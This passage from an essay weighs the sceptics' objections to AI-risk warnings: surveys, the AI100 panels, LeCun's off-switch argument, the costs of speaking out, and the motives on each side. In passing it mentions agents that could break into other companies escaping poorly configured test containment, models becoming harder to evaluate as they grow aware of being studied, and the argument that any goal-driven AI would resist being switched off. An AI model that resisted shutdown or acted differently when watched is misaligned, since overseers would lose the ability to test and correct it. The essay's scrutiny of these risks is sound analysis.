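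Elsewhere the panel was more careful. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* reports that the panel found "no cause for concern" about an imminent threat to humanity, a claim only about the near term.

The third AI100 report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford led a new panel, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Smith lists among the report's takeaways that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Those risks include cyberattacks and faked recordings, so the finding doesn't show that the 2016 panel was wrong about superhuman robots. But it does make that panel's confidence look misplaced, especially as the new panel also concluded that few people had predicted even five years earlier where AI would be.

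### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni's article of 2016 for MIT Technology Review appeared under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The headline suggests that experts thought the risk claim false, but his evidence was about dates. He had asked fellows of AAAI when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

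| Answer | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Only the 20 people who answered "never" had rejected the idea of superintelligence, and Etzioni had not asked even them whether it would be dangerous. Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as past the foreseeable horizon, and so counted people who gave that answer, including Russell, as unworried. They suggested that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

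Nick Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers and included a question about danger. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. That figure combines "on balance bad" with "extremely bad" outcomes, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. People who take the subject seriously may also have been more likely to reply. Still, it is better evidence than a survey that didn't include the question.

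Etzioni answered that claims about AI risk should be judged by data, and he agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He had not ruled out the risk. Inverse, an online magazine, quoted him as calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a time frame of 50 or 100 years or more.

Etzioni later said what would change his mind. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a piece in which he listed signs that human-level AI was getting close, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. They included AI doctors, fully self-driving cars, programs that frame their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what a pronoun refers to in a tricky sentence. This is the best form of the objection that the warnings came too early, because other people can check it. Language models have since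 become good at the pronoun puzzles, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, though they still can't drive everywhere a person can.

Etzioni also objected that the warnings did harm. He thought doomsday headlines distracted people from lost jobs and autonomous weapons, and he signed the AI100 passage about scaremongering and opposition to useful technology. So he made all three objections, and a reader who knew only the headline would have misunderstood which one his survey supported.

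### LeCun, Horvitz and a low probability

Yann LeCun came closest to arguing that the risk claim was false. He argued that evolution gave people the drives for self-preservation and control, and that engineers have no reason to build them into machines. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a post in which he replied to the claim that a robot told to fetch coffee might destroy everything in its way and stop anyone from switching it off. LeCun wrote that its makers would have to be extremely talented to build such a robot and also extremely careless to leave out the obvious safeguards.

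This is a substantive argument about machines. The usual reply to its first half is that a system with any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to the second half, that people skilled enough to build such systems would be careful enough to control them. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic built agents that could break into other companies, but misconfigured some of the tests that should have contained them. The incidents show that skilled engineers can be careless, but not that the agents had a drive to survive.

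LeCun nevertheless said, in a remark quoted by Slate Star Codex, that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to think about it and design precautions, as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering was widespread. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft compared the idea of a virtual receptionist taking over the world to a kite evolving into a 747, but he also thought the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small.

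Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, concluded that the two sides differed mainly about when to start preparing. He slightly overstated their agreement, since he also wrote that many researchers did not seem to understand how suddenly AI might improve. But Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), a column that mocked Gates, Musk and Stephen Hawking, also described time as the common thread in the researchers' answers.

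The charge that warnings would damage AI came partly from other people using LeCun's words. Slate magazine applied his 2013 attack on a start-up's hype to Musk's talk of demons, and added that failing to meet expectations fed by science fiction often leads to harsh cuts in research budgets.

| Speaker | The risk claim is false | It is too early | Saying it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | No | Yes, by hundreds of years or more | Distraction from jobs, then from 2023 bad laws |
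| Brooks | No, possible in principle | Yes, probably by centuries | Fear and wasted time |
| Etzioni | Only in a headline | Yes | Distraction and opposition to useful AI |
| LeCun | Largely, since machines need not want to survive | Yes, but worth some thought | Hype, though his 2013 target was a start-up |
| AI100 panel, 2016 | "Probably" | Yes | Opposition to useful AI |
| Atkinson | Largely | Yes, by about a century | Lost funding and a backlash |

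Among these speakers, only Robert Atkinson based his case against the warnings mainly on lost research funding. The researchers who dismissed the warnings relied mostly on predictions about timing. Time can show that those predictions were wrong, but testing a prediction about the warnings' effects requires looking at budgets, laws and polls.

### Consequences and truth

In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing described a crude argument from consequences that he called the "heads in the sand" objection. It held that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". Turing did not think it substantial enough to need refuting. People's dislike of the answer has no effect on whether a machine can think.

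Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classes both Turing's objection and one he calls "Keep it Quiet" as biased arguments for scepticism. People who make the second argue that public discussion of AI risk is better avoided because it could endanger research funding, bring on regulation or even cause another AI winter. But this isn't really a sceptical position, because people who believe the warnings can want silence too. They may want it more than people who think AI is safe, since a true warning will cause more panic once people have checked it.

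The danger of an AI winter is no reason to disbelieve the risk claim, but it may be a good reason to say less about the risk, or to describe it differently. Biologists sometimes withhold details that would help someone make a dangerous virus, and editors leave out the method when they report a suicide, even though the information is true. Atkinson made a similar point about tone when he said that people could ask for safe AI without scaring anyone.

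If experts say nothing, the public may assume that they see nothing to worry about. In Russell's account, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that calling attention to AI's risks was inappropriate because the culture of safety in advanced societies would remove the serious ones. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what might fail and finding ways to prevent it. It would stop working if everyone relied on it and nobody pointed out problems.

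### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why nobody can decide whether to speak by looking at the harm alone. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *r* the share of the danger that public discussion would remove, and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happened. On the other side, let *w* be the chance that the talk causes an AI winter and *C* the cost of that winter. Speaking then pays if

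*p* × *r* × *L* > *w* × *C*

Dividing both sides shows how many times larger than the winter the catastrophe has to be:

*L* / *C* > *w* / (*p* × *r*)

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that discussion removes 1 per cent of the danger and has a 20 per cent chance of causing a winter, which is generous to the objectors. In the panel with Atkinson, Nate Soares said that if people thought AI had a five per cent chance of wiping out humanity, it "would be a huge frickin' deal", as InsideSources reported. With *p* at that level, *p* × *r* is 0.0005, and the catastrophe must be more than 400 times as bad as the winter for discussion to be worthwhile. With *p* at 0.01 per cent, it must be more than 200,000 times as bad.

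Suppose both sides agree that extinction would be 10,000 times as bad as a winter, which is another invented figure. Someone who accepts Soares's five per cent should want the warning even if it is quite likely to do damage, while someone who puts the chance at 0.01 per cent should want silence. The break-even chance is 0.2 per cent. The two could agree completely about how funders behave and still give opposite advice because they disagree about how dangerous the machines are.

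Soares's remark was therefore a better answer to Atkinson than it first seemed. Soares only supposed the five per cent figure and gave no reason to believe it, but the complaint about lost funding leaves out any such figure. Atkinson thought full machine autonomy was about a century off, and his advice depends on that belief as much as on his view of legislators.

The three objections also affect different parts of the calculation. If the risk claim is false, *p* is close to zero. If the warnings come too early, the danger may be real, but *r* is small because nobody can yet do anything useful with the information. Ng raised this objection in his remark about productive work, and Russell used his asteroid analogy to argue that *r* shrinks again if people wait too long. If the warnings are harmful, *w* or *C* is large.

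The record since 2015 suggests that 20 per cent is too high for *w*, at least for a winter caused by frightened funders. If *w* is 1 per cent, the thresholds fall to 20 times for someone who believes the risk is five per cent and 10,000 times for someone who believes it is 0.01 per cent. Hype could still lead to disappointment, so the 1 per cent figure is also a guess.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. Discussion might increase the danger, for example if fear of superintelligence encourages more people to race to build it first. Musk warned about AI and then helped to found OpenAI, which became one of the leading competitors. If discussion does increase the danger, *r* is negative, and speaking isn't worthwhile however large *L* is. The harm a winter does also depends on whether the risk claim is true. If AI is harmless, a winter delays its benefits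 for years, including the reductions in medical errors and car accidents that Etzioni accused the pessimists of forgetting. If AI is dangerous, a winter might give people time to make it safe.

Yampolskiy suggests multiplying even a tiny probability by "the infinite value of the Universe", which he thinks defeats the sceptics. But if the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies the warning, however much harm it did, and the same would be true of every other story about the end of the world that nobody can completely rule out. One of the first comments under Alexander's essay compared AI risk to Pascal's Mugger, a thought experiment about a stranger who gets people to hand over money by threatening an absurdly large harm. Another reader answered that the comparison only works if the probability is tiny, and that many AI researchers thought it was not. The disagreement therefore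 depends on the size of *p*, as it did with the invented numbers.

### Pressure to keep quiet

Yampolskiy reports that a paper on malevolent AI, meaning AI designed to do harm, led senior researchers to contact its authors privately, concerned that it might affect the future development and funding of AI research. This is the most direct evidence that the worry existed within the field and that people acted on it. But he gives no names, dates or numbers and does not quote the messages. He describes expressions of concern rather than threats, and his account does not establish that anyone withdrew a paper.

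The paper was also an unusual case because it described how someone might build a malicious AI. A researcher might object to publishing that, since it could give ideas to the wrong people, without objecting to warnings in general. But the concern Yampolskiy reports was about money and the field's progress.

Russell wrote, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, that senior people who had never shown any public concern about AI risk were privately coming to think it very serious. They may have feared for their reputations, or they may not have finished thinking about it. Yampolskiy's list of objections to examine later includes the fear that important AI researchers might get angry and retaliate, though he doesn't say who felt it. Some people therefore probably said less than they believed, but we can't tell how many from these reports, which come from two men who wanted others to speak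 up.

### The sceptics' motives

Yampolskiy thinks the sceptics have an obvious conflict of interest because their careers, grants and shares depend on AI developing freely, which gives them reason to fear reviews, extra costs or a ban. He compares them with the tobacco companies that told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that denied a link to climate change "despite knowing better". The comparison is damaging because it implies that the sceptics also knew better, but it fails on that point. Nobody has produced evidence that Ng, Brooks or Etzioni privately believed the risk claim while denying it in public, and Etzioni and Brooks said openly that superhuman AI was possible.

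Yampolskiy quotes Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, as suggesting that superintelligence may threaten people's sense of self-worth, since it is hard to feel useful if computers will soon replace you, and that some people may reject true information for that reason. In a 2018 paper on scepticism as a political tool, Baum also separated intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, from politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose. The distinction is useful but hard for an outsider to apply, because both kinds of sceptic may use the same argument.

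Russell's suspicion that the AI100 panel had acted out of tribalism has the same weakness. He was right that it was odd for researchers to defend AI by saying it would never succeed. But the panel may have written a careless sentence because its members were tired of films about killer robots, and Brooks's essay suggests that something like this happened. A cruder version of the suspicion appeared in *Etzioni*, a forum thread about one of Etzioni's articles, where a commenter wrote, "It must be motivated cognition." The commenter refused to believe that a smart person could reach Etzioni's conclusion without a blind spot, and that assumption makes it hard to learn from smart people who disagree.

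Yoshua Bengio's change of mind is a better test of these theories. In early 2015 he was among the researchers whom Popular Science's columnist presented as unworried, though he did not rule out danger in the future. By 2023 he had signed the extinction statement. In 2026 he said in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* that people "can't be in total denial about those risks". Although "denial" is a psychological term, the reason he gave was that people were starting to see empirical evidence. The new safety report he was discussing drew on about 100 experts. It described the use of AI in real cyberattacks and how models are becoming harder to test as they grow more aware that researchers are studying them.

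Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning. The reputations of all three depended on AI, but Bengio and Hinton came to fear it and LeCun did not. A shared conflict of interest can't explain why they disagreed, although it may explain why the field as a whole was slow to take up AI risk.

### The motives of people who warn

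People who warn about AI have interests as well. Russell held a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and he adapted the essay in which he suspected his colleagues of tribalism from his own book, which had just gone on sale. Soares ran an organisation whose purpose depends on the danger being real, and he later co-wrote a book with the danger in its title. Yampolskiy has built his career on AI safety. In his paper, he judges sceptics against the "scientific consensus" of the AI safety community, whose members probably joined it because they already believed in the risk.

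The largest financial interests are at the companies. Dario Amodei warns about AI and also runs Anthropic, which began selling shares to the public on the day the blogger Zvi published his weekly news round-up, *AI #195*. Zvi also noted that Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, had pledged to donate his shares. If he does, he will have given up a financial reason to exaggerate. He may still want attention, or to be proved right, and people sometimes sacrifice a great deal for false beliefs.

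Musk is harder to classify. He said he had invested in the AI start-up Vicarious to "keep an eye" on the technology rather than to make money. He praised the leading companies for taking safety seriously, but a co-founder of Vicarious told Popular Science that the company was doing nothing about superintelligence. Musk could have sincerely believed in the danger while being careless about the facts.

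In the comments under his essay, Alexander complained about people who distrust AI researchers' warnings as biased and everyone else's as ignorant. Such people, he wrote, have "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". A reader objected that both groups might really be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but anyone who believes it has no experts left to rely on and must judge the arguments for themselves.

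A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take his word. When Ng said that he saw no realistic path from his current work to evil AI, he was partly asking people to trust his experience, so it was reasonable to consider who employed him. Amodei asks for the same kind of trust when he describes what Anthropic's unreleased models can do. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check his claims, which is one reason his proposal to admit them is more useful than any assurance of his good intentions.

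Readers can judge the argument about off switches with much less trust in the person making it. Even if Russell had written about it only to sell books, a critic would still have to find a mistake to refute the argument.
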